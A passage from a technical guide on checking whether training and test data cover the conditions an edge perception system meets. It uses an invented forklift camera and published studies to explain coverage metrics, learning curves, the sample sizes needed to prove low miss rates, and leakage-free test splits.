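The χ² test is designed to detect any difference that chance is unlikely to explain, and in a large dataset that includes differences too small to matter. For example, a dataset might have 51 per cent of its images in daylight, 15 at dusk, 24.5 at night and 9.5 in low sun, against a target of 50, 15, 25 and 10. With 1,000 images, χ² is 0.55, far below 7.8, the usual limit for four categories. With 100,000 images in the same proportions, χ² is 55 and the dataset fails. In the DLR data, even the time until closest approach failed the test, although it matched its target almost exactly.

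Cramér's V removes the effect of size by dividing by the number of images n:

V = √(χ² / n)

For the almost perfect dataset, V is 0.023 whether it has 1,000 images or 100,000.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence also compares proportions rather than counts. With P for the target share of each condition and Q for its share in the dataset, the formula is:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

It is zero when the proportions match, and it grows quickly when the dataset has very little of a condition that is common in the field. The table shows both measures for the forklift's actual light proportions.

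| Light | Field, P | Dataset, Q | P × ln(P / Q) | (Q − P)² / P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.235 | 0.180 |
| Dusk | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| Night | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.255 | 0.102 |
| Low sun | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.230 | 0.081 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The KL divergence is 0.31, and V is the square root of 0.38, or 0.62. Stefani and colleagues propose rating a divergence from 0.30 to 0.50 as "poor" and failing anything higher, and failing a V of 0.40 or higher. The forklift's dataset is therefore poor by KL divergence and fails by V. The researchers set these thresholds themselves, adapting them from general statistical conventions.

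Half of V is an upper limit on the share of images that would have to move to another category for the dataset to match the target. Here the limit is 31 per cent and the true share is 30 per cent, which is the surplus of daylight images.

An empty category affects the measures very differently. If the forklift's makers replaced their few low-sun images with daylight ones, V would rise only from 0.62 to 0.64, but the KL divergence would be infinite. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving each empty bin a share of one in a million. The forklift's divergence would then be 1.23. With a share of one in a thousand it would be 0.54, so two teams can compare results only if they use the same share.

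The DLR data show how a dataset can span a condition and still have the wrong proportions. The recorded relative altitudes spanned 93 per cent of the required range and filled 89.65 per cent of the bins. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target distribution was much wider. The KL divergence was 1.04, a clear fail. Under the researchers' own rule, altitude had already failed because some bins were empty.

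But they report a Cramér's V of 0.17 for altitude, which counts as "good". That is hard to reconcile with their formula, because it would mean that at most 8 per cent of the data were in the wrong bins. In their discussion they mention a further division by the degrees of freedom, 99 for 100 bins, which the formula does not include. If they divided by 99 inside the square root, V without that division would be about 1.7, and altitude would fail on both measures. The published values should therefore not be compared with the forklift's 0.62.

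Even a clear fail may result from an inaccurate target. Stefani and colleagues had no operational data for this demonstration, so they assumed a bell-shaped distribution for altitude. They acknowledge that real encounters, like their data, are concentrated at small altitude differences, and that their assumption partly explains the poor result. The forklift's target has the same weakness if the makers estimated it from a single season.

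Both measures also treat each condition separately. A dataset could match the field perfectly for light and for air and still contain no examples of rain at night, so the makers also need the pair count. Neither measure accounts for how well the model performs in each condition.

### Images without condition labels

Few recordings come with labels for posture or glare, and adding them by hand is slow. Makers can instead compare images through the features that a model computes, the list of numbers that it derives from an image before it produces its scores. If φ(x) is the list for a field image x, its distance from the training data is the distance to the nearest training image t:

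d(x) = min over t of ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖

With only two features, a field image at (0.2, 0.9) whose nearest training image is at (0.5, 0.5) has a distance of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

Whether 0.5 is large depends on the distances between familiar recordings. The forklift's makers could set aside some complete recordings from their original sites and find the distance that 95 per cent of those images stay below. If they set aside single images instead, neighbouring images from the same video would make the distances misleadingly small. About 5 per cent of familiar images should exceed the limit. If 12 per cent of 10,000 pilot images exceed it, something has changed, and a person can look through a few hundred of those 1,200 images for a common feature, which might be wet floors. Feature distance can therefore help people find a condition that nobody had listed, which counting pairs cannot do.

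Evidence from materials science is encouraging. *A budget-dependent crossover between coverage- and response-based training-set selection* (2026) examines a network that predicts the forces between atoms. It reports rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 between feature distance and error on three datasets, where 1 would mean that ranking the examples by distance and by error gives the same order. Distance alone explained 75 to 84 per cent of the variation in error.

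The same study compared ways of choosing new training examples for carbon with defects. Choosing examples to fill gaps in the feature space gave an average error of 221, only slightly better than the 227 from random choice. Choosing the examples with the largest errors gave 314, which suggests that makers who collect only their camera's worst failures may also do worse than with random choice.

Feature distance may work less well for camera images than for atoms, as the poor results of out-of-distribution detection in Baek and colleagues' dark room suggest. The earlier toy forklift model shows one way this can happen. A crouching person in low sun had as little contrast as an empty patch, so feature distance would class that image as familiar, because the model has already discarded the information that distinguishes the person from an empty doorway. A larger, general-purpose network may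 preserve more of these differences, and the makers can run one on a workstation even if it would not fit on the truck.

Features can also help produce the missing labels. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) used 90,000 driving scenes from Nuro, which operates autonomous vehicles. A mostly automated tool designed by experts labelled 10,000 of them with 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a car turning across another's path. The researchers trained a large model that takes images and text as input on part of this set, and used it to label the other 80,000 scenes. They then trained a much smaller network to predict the labels from features the vehicle's software had already computed.

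On test scenes labelled by the experts, the small network had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the large model. It took about 7 seconds per scene, while the large model took 69 seconds and a human annotator needs 10 to 15 minutes. This makes it fast enough for labelling a whole archive to be practical, but it can only detect types of conflict that somebody has already defined.

### Field proportions or extra hazards

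If low sun occurs 10 per cent of the time in the field, a forklift dataset that matches the field has 10 per cent of its images in low sun, even if low sun causes most of the danger. Adding thousands of hazardous scenes may improve the model but make the KL divergence worse. The two DLR methods can conflict in the same way. Adding one row for each of the 74,415 empty combinations would enlarge the simulation data by 4 per cent, but adding a hundred rows for each would add 7.4 million, nearly four times the existing data, and greatly change the proportions.

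The conflict largely disappears when the makers decide what each dataset is for.

| Purpose | Suitable mix |
|---|---|
| Training the model | More rare hazards than the field supplies, plus ordinary scenes |
| Setting the score at which the truck brakes | Field proportions, especially of people and empty scenes |
| Measuring the overall miss rate | Field proportions, or separate rates weighted by field share |
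| Measuring the miss rate in low sun | As many independent low-sun encounters as possible |

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018), a study of criminal records, found that a classifier with acceptable results on a random test set could do badly on minority groups. It also found that adding data for those groups improved the results for them.

Cody and colleagues, however, found no benefit when they retrained their digit network only on images with missing pairs. Mixing 50 or 100 such images into a random sample lowered the network's best accuracy. They measured average accuracy, so the network may still have improved on the rare images. They got better results by sampling from the whole region of the map around the missing pairs. For the forklift, that suggests recording upright people in low sun and crouching people in daylight, as well as crouching people in low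 sun.

Adding hazards to the training data can also distort the scores. If people appear in half the training images but only 5 per cent of field images, the model's scores for people will be too high in the field. Suppose the scores are accurate for the training mix, and that people and empty scenes look the same in the field as in training. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 in training that a person is present. The odds that any given image contains a person are 1 to 1 in training but 1 to 19 in the field, so the corrected odds are 9 to 19, a probability of 32 per cent. The truck may still be right to brake at that probability, but whoever sets the threshold should know the corrected figure.

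For testing, the makers can collect as many low-sun encounters as they like, provided that they weight the miss rate in each kind of light by that light's share of encounters in the field, as before. If the test set had equal numbers of people in each kind of light, the unweighted average in the earlier example would be 1.6 per cent instead of the correct 0.95. Weighting works only if the field shares are right and every important condition has its own label.

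### Wrong labels, unlisted factors and repeated scenes

Labelling errors tend to hide gaps. Suppose 100 of 10,000 forklift images show low sun, and an automatic labeller finds 90 of them but also applies the label to 2 per cent of the other 9,900. It labels 288 images as low sun, 198 of them wrongly. Low sun then appears to make up 2.9 per cent of the dataset instead of 1 per cent, so the KL divergence improves without any new images. The effect can be worse for pairs, because a single wrong label is enough to remove a pair from the missing list. The large model in the driving study by Yildiz and colleagues agreed with the reference labels 84.5 per cent of the time, which may be accurate enough for rough totals but not for confirming that a rare pair is present. Rare pairs contain few images, so a person can check every image.

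Even if every label is correct, the labels are incomplete when the list of factors leaves one out. In the driving data that Braat and colleagues examined, 5,457 scenes from Singapore and 1,618 from Boston matched none of the nine patterns. One of these scenes seems to show the car in a car park. An "unknown" group like theirs would not have caught the forklift's wet floor, because the wet-floor images have a valid value for every listed factor.

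A condition can also be present in large numbers without much variety. At ten images a second, a camera takes 300 images of a half-minute encounter. The forklift's makers can reveal this by counting more than images:

| Invented forklift data | Low sun, crouching | Day, upright |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 600 | 40,000 |
| Encounters | 2 | 900 |
| People | 1 | 35 |
| Doors or aisles | 1 | 12 |
| Days | 1 | 60 |

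All 600 images of crouching in low sun show one worker at one door on one evening, so the model could learn to recognise his jacket. The number of images alone makes this condition look reasonably well covered.

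## Working out how much data is enough

In the invented forklift data, the 600 images of people crouching in low sun came from only two encounters. Two encounters are clearly too few, but the count doesn't show how many would be enough. The makers need separate figures for training and testing. They can calculate the testing figure before they collect any data, but they have to find the training figure by experiment.

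### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training data grow. To draw one, the makers train the same model on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of their encounters, and test each version on a fixed test set that shares no recordings with the training data. They should add whole encounters rather than single images, and keep the mix of conditions the same at every size. Training several times at each size shows how much of the difference between sizes could be due to chance. Each important subset of the data needs its own curve, because the overall curve mostly reflects performance in daylight.

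Suppose the invented forklift camera gives these results, with 1,000 low-sun encounters in the test set.

| Training encounters | Of which in low sun | Miss rate, other light | Miss rate, low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.4% | 8.7% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| 8,000 | 80 | 0.5% | 5.0% |

In other light, four times the data halves the miss rate. In low sun, progress is slower, and the makers want to know what it would take to reach 2 per cent. Errors often follow a power law, where x is the amount of data, y is the error, and the makers fit β and the negative exponent c to their results:

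y = βx^c

A second version adds a floor, ε, which no amount of data can remove:

y = ε + βx^c

The makers can't tell from the four low-sun results which curve is right. Both curves match those results to within about 0.2 percentage points, and chance alone moves a miss rate measured on 1,000 encounters by about 0.7 points either way. But the plain power law predicts a miss rate of 2 per cent with 32 times the data, while the other curve never falls below 3 per cent.

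They can still use the table to avoid wasted effort. Only 1 in 100 of their encounters is in low sun. If the model learns about low sun mainly from those encounters, about 2,500 extra ones might improve its performance on this slice as much as 248,000 extra encounters of every kind.

### Extrapolations from driving data

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, checked extrapolations of this kind against real results. Their model predicts a car's path from camera images, and they trained it on 16 hours of driving, then 32, and so on up to 8,192. They fitted curves to the results up to 2,048 hours, then used the curves to predict how much data the model would need to reach the errors they had measured at 4,096 and 8,192 hours.

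| Manoeuvre | Predicted hours where the true figure was 4,096 | Predicted hours where the true figure was 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,593 | 4,793 |
| Lane keeping | 2,609 | 4,931 |
| Lane change | 2,879 | 10,000 |
| Turning | 1,961 | 2,789 |

Seven of the eight predictions were too low. For all manoeuvres together, the curve predicted that 545 more hours would be enough, but 2,048 more were needed. The first prediction for turning was lower than the amount of data the researchers had already used. A team that budgets from a learning curve should therefore expect to need more data than the curve predicts, even for a single doubling.

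Naumann and colleagues then fitted the curve to all their results and extrapolated it. A 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, a 3 per cent improvement 29,000, and a 5 per cent improvement 273,000, or 31 years of continuous driving. The amounts rise so steeply because the fitted curve's floor is only about 7 per cent below the error at 8,192 hours. A 10 per cent improvement would therefore be impossible with any amount of data.

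That floor was a limit of the model rather than of the task. With an image-processing part about twice as large, the network reached the same error using roughly 3,000 hours of data. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), which draws on about 500,000 hours of driving, also finds that bigger datasets need bigger models, with model size growing 1.5 times as fast as the data. An edge device limits the size of its model, so its learning curve may flatten while a larger model would still be improving. If a larger model trained on the same data does much better in low sun, the makers may gain more by adding memory than by collecting more recordings.

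Error can also keep falling after a system has stopped getting better at its task. Naumann and colleagues put their models in control of a simulated car on two quiet stretches of motorway and measured how far it drove before leaving the road. The distance levelled off at about one kilometre after 256 hours of training data, although the error in the predicted path kept falling. They attribute this partly to small mistakes carrying the car into positions that no recorded driver was ever in. For the forklift, this means plotting the share of people for whom the truck would have braked too late, since accuracy on single images could keep improving without making them safer.

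Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, studied what driving models learn as the data grow. For one model that imitated recorded drivers, the collision rate and other results levelled off after about 20,000 scenes. They also examined the model's internal numbers to see where it predicted other vehicles would go. With more data, it became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in simulated near-collisions it still recognised the critical vehicle too late. When they removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier, the models drove worse, apparently because they had learned to rely partly on irrelevant traffic. Jeon and colleagues point out that most recorded driving is uneventful, so a larger random sample mainly adds more uneventful driving.

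The content of the extra data matters as much as the amount. Jeon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a robotics study by Lin and colleagues in which performance improved steadily with the number of different environments and objects.

### A radar with too little data

*Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (Huang, Prabhakara and colleagues, 2025) reports a learning curve that had not begun to flatten. The researchers wanted a cheap radar chip to map its surroundings almost as well as lidar, and they used lidar data as the correct answers for training. Their dataset, which they describe as the largest of its kind, contained a million samples from 29 hours of recording. They trained 20 models of five sizes on between 10 and 100 per cent of the training data. Ten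 times as much data lowered the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, by about 20 per cent.

To estimate when more data would stop helping, they trained a model on the test set itself and took its loss as the lowest achievable. They then extended the learning curve as a straight line until it reached that loss, at about 100 times their data, or 3,000 hours. For a second estimate, they noted that their models stopped improving after about ten passes through the data and compared this with the number of samples that image models process before they saturate. This gave a range of 10 to 1,000 times their data.

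Huang and colleagues call the figure of 100 an order-of-magnitude estimate. The straight line can't continue past that point and could bend long before it. Their smaller training sets also contained the opening part of every recording, so the curve mostly shows the value of longer recordings and may show little about the value of recording in new places. They recorded only in daylight and fair weather, so even a hundred times as much data collected the same way would include no recordings made in rain.

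More data may not fix some of the failures either. The model recognised people by the way walking changes the radar signal, so it often missed people who stood or sat still, which would be a serious weakness around a forklift.

Some of the improvements took much less work than recording 3,000 hours of data. Common processing steps discard part of the raw radar signal, and using them raised the loss by 28 to 32 per cent, more than removing nine tenths of the data did. Training a model on one task before adapting it to another helped as much as having up to five times the data. It makes sense to look for gains like these before recording for another year.

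### Encounters needed to prove a low miss rate

Suppose the forklift's makers want to show that the camera misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000. If it misses people at a rate p, the chance that it detects everyone in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, a camera with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 must have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

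n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The makers therefore need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the general rule is n ≈ 3 / p. The same rule gives the earlier figure of 300 approaches for a 1 per cent failure rate. The confidence level describes the test rather than the individual camera, because it limits how often a camera that isn't good enough would pass.

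A good camera can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, the chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss is only 22 per cent. The makers can allow a few misses if they test more encounters.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
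| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% |

The last row matches a calculation in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) that 19,439 samples would give a camera this good at least an 80 per cent chance of passing. So 3,000 is a minimum, and makers who budget for only that many are relying on either luck or a camera far better than the requirement. The makers also have to choose a row before they start. If they check the total every week and stop when it looks favourable, a bad camera will pass more than 5 per cent of the time. If they retrain the model after a miss, they need new encounters for the next test.

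The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. To make the same claim about low sun alone, the makers need 3,000 low-sun encounters. Low sun occurs in 10 per cent of encounters in the field, so they would have to record about 30,000 encounters at random to get that many. Repeating the test for each of the 396 combinations on the forklift's list would take almost 1.2 million encounters. The makers will have to group the combinations and reserve the strictest claims for those that the hazard analysis ranked highest.

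They should also check that a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is strict enough. A truck with 20 encounters a day on 250 days a year has 5,000 encounters a year, so at that rate it would miss five people a year.

### Dividing the proof into parts

Proving that a whole vehicle is safe can take far more data. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated what it would take to prove directly that an automated car's perception causes fewer deaths than human drivers do. They started from at least 250 million kilometres per fatal accident in Germany, tripled that figure for statistical reasons, and required the car to be at least ten times safer than a human driver. In the best case, testers would have to label 1.5 trillion images at a cost of 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. They call several of their assumptions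 ad hoc, but the task would be impractical even if those assumptions were far off.

Testers can reduce the data they need by proving parts of the claim separately. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give the example of a car that should have fewer than one collision with a stationary obstacle per 100,000 kilometres. Proving this directly would take about 300,000 kilometres of driving without a collision. Testers can instead show from road statistics that there is less than one obstacle per 100 kilometres, and from separate tests that the car fails to brake for fewer than 1 obstacle in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives the required limit. If each part has 95 per cent confidence, the combined claim has at least 90 per cent. The method works only if the obstacles in the tests are like those on the road.

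Combining two detectors could reduce the data needed even further. If their misses were independent, the makers could show that both miss the same person less than once in 1,000 times by showing that each misses less than 3.2 per cent of the time, since 0.032 × 0.032 is about 0.001. Under the formula in Gottschalk and colleagues, about 117 encounters without a miss would be enough for each detector.

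But when Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on small image datasets, the errors of even the most dissimilar networks had a correlation of about 0.6. With that correlation, two detectors that each miss 3.2 per cent of people would both miss the same person about 1.9 per cent of the time, which is 19 times the limit. Today's detectors may behave differently, but the makers would have to prove it by counting joint misses, the rare events they hoped to avoid counting.

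### Images that repeat one another

The calculations so far assume independent encounters, and successive images of one encounter are not independent. If N images come from recordings of m images each, and misses within a recording have a correlation of ρ, the images are worth only this many independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the makers have 30,000 images from 100 recordings of 300 images each, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 299 × 0.5 = 150.5, so the images count as about 200 independent ones. If the camera missed nobody, the makers have shown that its miss rate is below 1.5 per cent, whereas 30,000 independent images would have shown that it was below 1 in 10,000. To show a lower rate, they need more recordings rather than a faster camera, because even an unlimited number of images from these 100 recordings would count as no more than 200.

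In other cases the correlation fades with time. Huang and colleagues used a formula for this in their radar tests, where ρₜ is the correlation between results t images apart:

N_eff = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring images and shrinks by a tenth with each further image, the sum in brackets is 9 and the divisor is 19. The 30,000 images would then count as about 1,600, and longer recordings would add to the total. Whether this formula suits the forklift depends on what causes the misses, because a passing reflection fades within seconds but a dark jacket stays dark for the whole encounter. With no misses, the makers can't measure the correlation between misses and would have to estimate it from the detector's scores or from an earlier version. Counting each encounter once avoids the problem, as long as the encounters don't all involve the same few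 workers.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this choice can matter. The team ran a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of driving and found three events in which it missed a safety-relevant object, lasting 17 images in total. They treated every image as a new situation, which gives 12.1 misses per hour (the paper prints "per second", which must be a slip). Counting events instead gives 2.1 per hour. Seventeen independent misses would put the true rate between about 7 and 19 per hour with 95 per cent confidence, whereas three events put it between 0.4 and 6. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and say they plan to take the duration of errors into account.

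### The chance of meeting something new

A test doesn't show how often the camera will meet conditions that have not yet occurred. To estimate this, the forklift's makers can use a larger log to repeat the Good-Turing estimate from their pilot. Suppose the log contains 2,000 independent encounters, and 40 combinations of conditions appear exactly once. The chance that the next encounter brings an unseen combination is about 40 / 2,000, or 2 per cent.

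The reason becomes clear if the makers take one encounter out of the log and treat it as the next to arrive. Its combination is new only if no other encounter in the log has it. That is true of 40 of the 2,000 encounters, so a randomly chosen encounter would have had a new combination 2 per cent of the time.

For a truck with 5,000 encounters a year, 2 per cent means about 100 encounters with combinations missing from the log. These encounters are unlikely to share a single cause. By the same 3 / n rule, any combination that occurred in more than about 0.15 per cent of encounters would probably have appeared in the first 2,000, so the missing 2 per cent must consist of at least a dozen or so rarer combinations, and possibly hundreds.

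The estimate is only as good as its assumptions:

- The encounters are independent. Forty odd combinations from one unusual afternoon would count as 40 surprises when they had a single cause.
- As with the pilot estimate, future encounters come from the same mix.
- The labels are correct. If labellers make 20 mistakes and each creates a combination that occurs nowhere else, half of the 40 are false.
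- The list of conditions is detailed enough. With only "day" and "night" on the list, nothing would ever be new. If the list included the exact position of every pallet, every encounter would be.

The estimate also has sampling error. If another 15 combinations appeared exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95 per cent range of about 1.2 to 2.8 per cent. A new combination is not necessarily dangerous, because the camera may handle most of them well. It may also miss people in combinations that appear many times in the data.

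### Can a large fleet meet every rare event?

In a statement that appears in NHTSA's July 2026 letter, Tesla claims its fleet has driven enough miles to prepare FSD for any scenario, "no matter how rare". Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued the opposite, that rare events are too numerous and varied for a developer to collect them all by driving.

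Tesla's side has a good initial case because its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 75 billion miles a year. The fleet would encounter a once-in-a-billion-miles event about 75 times a year, while a test fleet driving 10 million miles a year would encounter it about once a century. No other method of collecting data finds such rare real events so quickly.

But the conclusion depends on how many kinds of rare event there are. In each of two hypothetical worlds, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles.

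| Invented example | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in a billion miles | Once in a trillion miles |
| Surprises in a year of 75 billion miles | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kinds that occur at least once that year | All 1,000 | About 72,000 |
| Share of the next year's surprises that are new | Almost none | About 93% |

Tesla's argument works in world A. In world B, even if engineers perfectly fixed every kind of surprise seen in the first year, the second year would bring only 7 per cent fewer surprises. Koopman argues that real roads resemble world B. A fleet operator could check this by sorting its incidents into kinds and applying the Good-Turing estimate. If most incidents are the only one of their kind, most of the next incidents will probably be of new kinds.

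Tesla's best counterargument is that a model doesn't need training examples of every kind of event. A model that brakes for a mattress on the road may well brake for a sofa, even if a catalogue of events lists them separately. This is a reasonable hope, since all machine learning depends on generalisation, but mileage alone doesn't show that it happens. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, more data improved ordinary driving, but the models were still slow to recognise the critical vehicle in a near-collision. Their models were small by industrial standards, so the result doesn't refute Tesla's argument, but it shows that performance in rare, dangerous situations can lag behind average performance.

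The events also have to reach the training set. If the cars in world A sent back 1 per cent of their surprising events, the 75 examples of each kind would fall to fewer than one a year. Cars usually send data in response to a set trigger, such as a sudden stop or an uncertain score, and a detector that confidently misses a person may cause neither.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility raises a different problem for the claim, because the agency describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common" conditions. Whatever caused the crashes, driving through these conditions many times did not guarantee that the system could cope with them.

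A large fleet is more useful for estimating the overall accident rate. Showing that the rate is below one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres takes about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident, which a fleet at Tesla's stated pace covers in less than three days. However, the stated mileage is for the whole fleet and presumably includes human driving. With FSD engaged, the accident rate depends on both the software and the supervising driver, and Tesla's count of crashes may be incomplete.

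On this evidence, Tesla's scale gives it an advantage in finding rare events, but it does not follow that Tesla can find them "no matter how rare". Most makers of edge devices don't have that scale. If the forklift's makers sold 200 trucks, the fleet would have a million encounters a year. A one-in-a-million event would then happen about once a year, and nobody would receive an image of it if the cameras reported only whether the truck had braked.

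## Testing on places, people and times left out of training

A test of 3,000 encounters measures how well the invented forklift camera performs on the places, people and days it includes. Whether the result applies to a new customer's warehouse depends on how the makers separated the test recordings from the training recordings.

### Why a random split misleads

Shuffling all the images and setting aside a fifth of them for testing is the quickest method, but it causes data leakage, in which information about the test set gets into training. The 300 images of a half-minute encounter are nearly identical. After shuffling, about 60 of them are in the test set, and for 96 per cent of those, the training set contains an image taken a tenth of a second earlier or later. The model can therefore score well by remembering a worker's jacket or a particular aisle.

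Motion sensors have the same problem because developers usually cut the recordings into overlapping windows. If a window contains L readings and a new one starts every s readings, neighbouring windows share (L − s) / L of their readings. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) used phones to locate a person in a disused silver mine from small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. With windows of 700 readings and a new window at every reading, neighbouring windows share 99.86 per cent of their readings.

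They trained 112 versions of their model in three ways. The scores below are precision (the share of predictions for a place that are right), averaged over 95 combinations of place and walking direction.

| Left out of training | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random windows | 0.992 |
| One phone | 0.797 |
| One person, with that person's test phone | 0.532 |

Only two people walked the mine, so the last figure depends on one person. That person also marked the locations by hand while walking, so some of the drop may come from differences in when the two walkers pressed the button. The figure for a new phone may be too favourable, because the phones were carried together in one bracket and the held-out phone apparently recorded the same walks as the others.

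The random split was also useless for choosing between models. Among the 96 versions that could learn the task, rank on random windows had almost no relation to rank on a new phone or a new person. Adding the phone's orientation to a full magnetic reading improved the score on random windows but lowered it on new phones and new people, so a team that relied on the random split would have chosen the wrong inputs.

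Leakage is common in published research. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found it in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines. The paper also lists unusually high accuracy and a lack of confusion between classes among the warning signs. Splitting by participant number does not always prevent leakage. In one public set of wrist-sensor recordings, *IMU-Bench* (2026) found that the data for test participant 48 were an exact copy of the data for training participant 46. Makers should search for duplicate files before they split the data.

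### Choosing what to leave out

A grouped split puts everything from one person, site, device or period on the same side. Each choice leaves something untested.

| Left out of training | What the test shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People | Performance on someone new | Reliance on a familiar room |
| Sites | Performance in a new building | Seasonal problems, if the team recorded every site in the same months |
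| Devices | Performance on a new unit | Faults that all the units share |
| The latest recordings | Performance after the training period | Problems with new people or sites |

*Human Activity Recognition using Ceiling-Mounted Multi-Radar Sensors* (2026) gives an example of the first gap. Accuracy was 74 per cent with a random split and 68 per cent on new people. However, each activity usually took place in its own part of the room, and the model had partly learned where people sat or stood instead of how they moved. Without information about position, accuracy fell to 46 per cent with a random split and 44 per cent on new people, compared with 36 per cent for always guessing the most common activity. Testing new people in the same room could not reveal this reliance on position, but testing in a new room with different furniture might have.

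The drop varies too much for makers to subtract a standard amount from a random-split score. It was 6 percentage points for the ceiling radar and more than 40 in the mine. *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for activity recognition on edge devices, cites an average loss of ten points when developers prevent the same people and overlapping windows from appearing in both the training and test sets.

With few people or sites, the result depends heavily on which ones the makers leave out of training. Leave-one-out testing reduces this problem by training on all the people but one, testing on that person, and repeating the process for everyone. The makers should publish each person's result as well as the average. In *Robust Continuous Human Activity Recognition Using Deep Learning and Distributed Radar Sensors* (2026), accuracy on 14 people ranged from 77.5 to 93.1 per cent. For someone who moves like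 the participant with the lowest score, the device will be much less accurate than the average.

The right split between training and test data depends on the claim. *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026) points out that the same split can cause leakage when the claim is about new people, yet be appropriate for comparing models within a defined group. A wristband that its owner trains for a week can fairly be tested on that owner's data from a later week. A forklift camera for sale to any warehouse will be used in new buildings, around new workers, at later dates and on a new unit, so the final test should use buildings, workers, dates and a unit that were all left out of training.

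A test that combines several changes does not show which one caused a drop in performance. The makers can find out by changing one thing at a time. *Activity Recognition Using mm-Wave Radar and Deep Learning* (2026) does this by testing a radar on random samples, on a known person in a new setting, and on an unknown person.

Platte and colleagues ran a combined test 34 months after their first recordings, using the unchanged models, a phone that had not existed at the time of those recordings and the person they had left out of training. For the best type of input, median precision was 0.42 on the places they could still reach, compared with 0.66 for the same person in the original test. Some of the drop comes from the test itself, because the original markers were gone and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions.

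### Wildlife cameras at new locations

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, includes photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that switch on when an animal passes. The researchers trained a model to recognise 182 categories of animal in photographs from more than 200 cameras. Its F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 47.0 on new photographs from the cameras used in training and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras. Background, lighting, camera angle and the mix of species all vary from place to place. The drop may be smaller for current models, but the experiment shows that training on data from even 200 sites does not guarantee good results at a new site.

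A model may also score lower at a new site because the site is harder. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to count. *WILDS* tested this by training a second wheat model on a mixture that included some images from the new regions. It scored 63.3 per cent on images from those regions, compared with 49.6 per cent for the first model, which was trained without any. The first model therefore scored lower because it lacked suitable training data, not because the images were too hard.

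The forklift's makers can make the same comparison. If the camera does badly at a new warehouse, they can add half of that warehouse's recordings to the training data and test on the other half, with no worker appearing in both halves. As in the earlier retraining check, an improvement would point to a gap in the training data. They would then need another warehouse, not yet used for training or testing, for the final test. *WILDS* likewise uses separate cameras for training, tuning and final testing.

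The drops in *WILDS* are larger than a typical project should expect, because the researchers deliberately selected datasets with large ones.

### Fall detectors and real falls

A fall detector is a wearable sensor that calls for help when its owner falls. Recording 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of wear, so developers usually ask healthy volunteers to fall onto mats.

Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, ran 13 published detectors on 29 real falls and found that they detected 57 per cent on average. The detector with the best balance between detections and false alarms found 24 of the 29 falls (83 per cent) and raised about five false alarms a day. In its developers' own test, it had found every simulated fall and raised 0.6 false alarms a day. It mainly missed real falls with a weak impact,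 such as those onto a bed or against a wall, which are common among older people but unlike a volunteer's drop onto a mat.

The sample was small. With 24 of 29 falls detected, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 64 to 94 per cent. Most of the falls came from patients with a rare neurological disease, and the detectors used fixed thresholds instead of learning from data.

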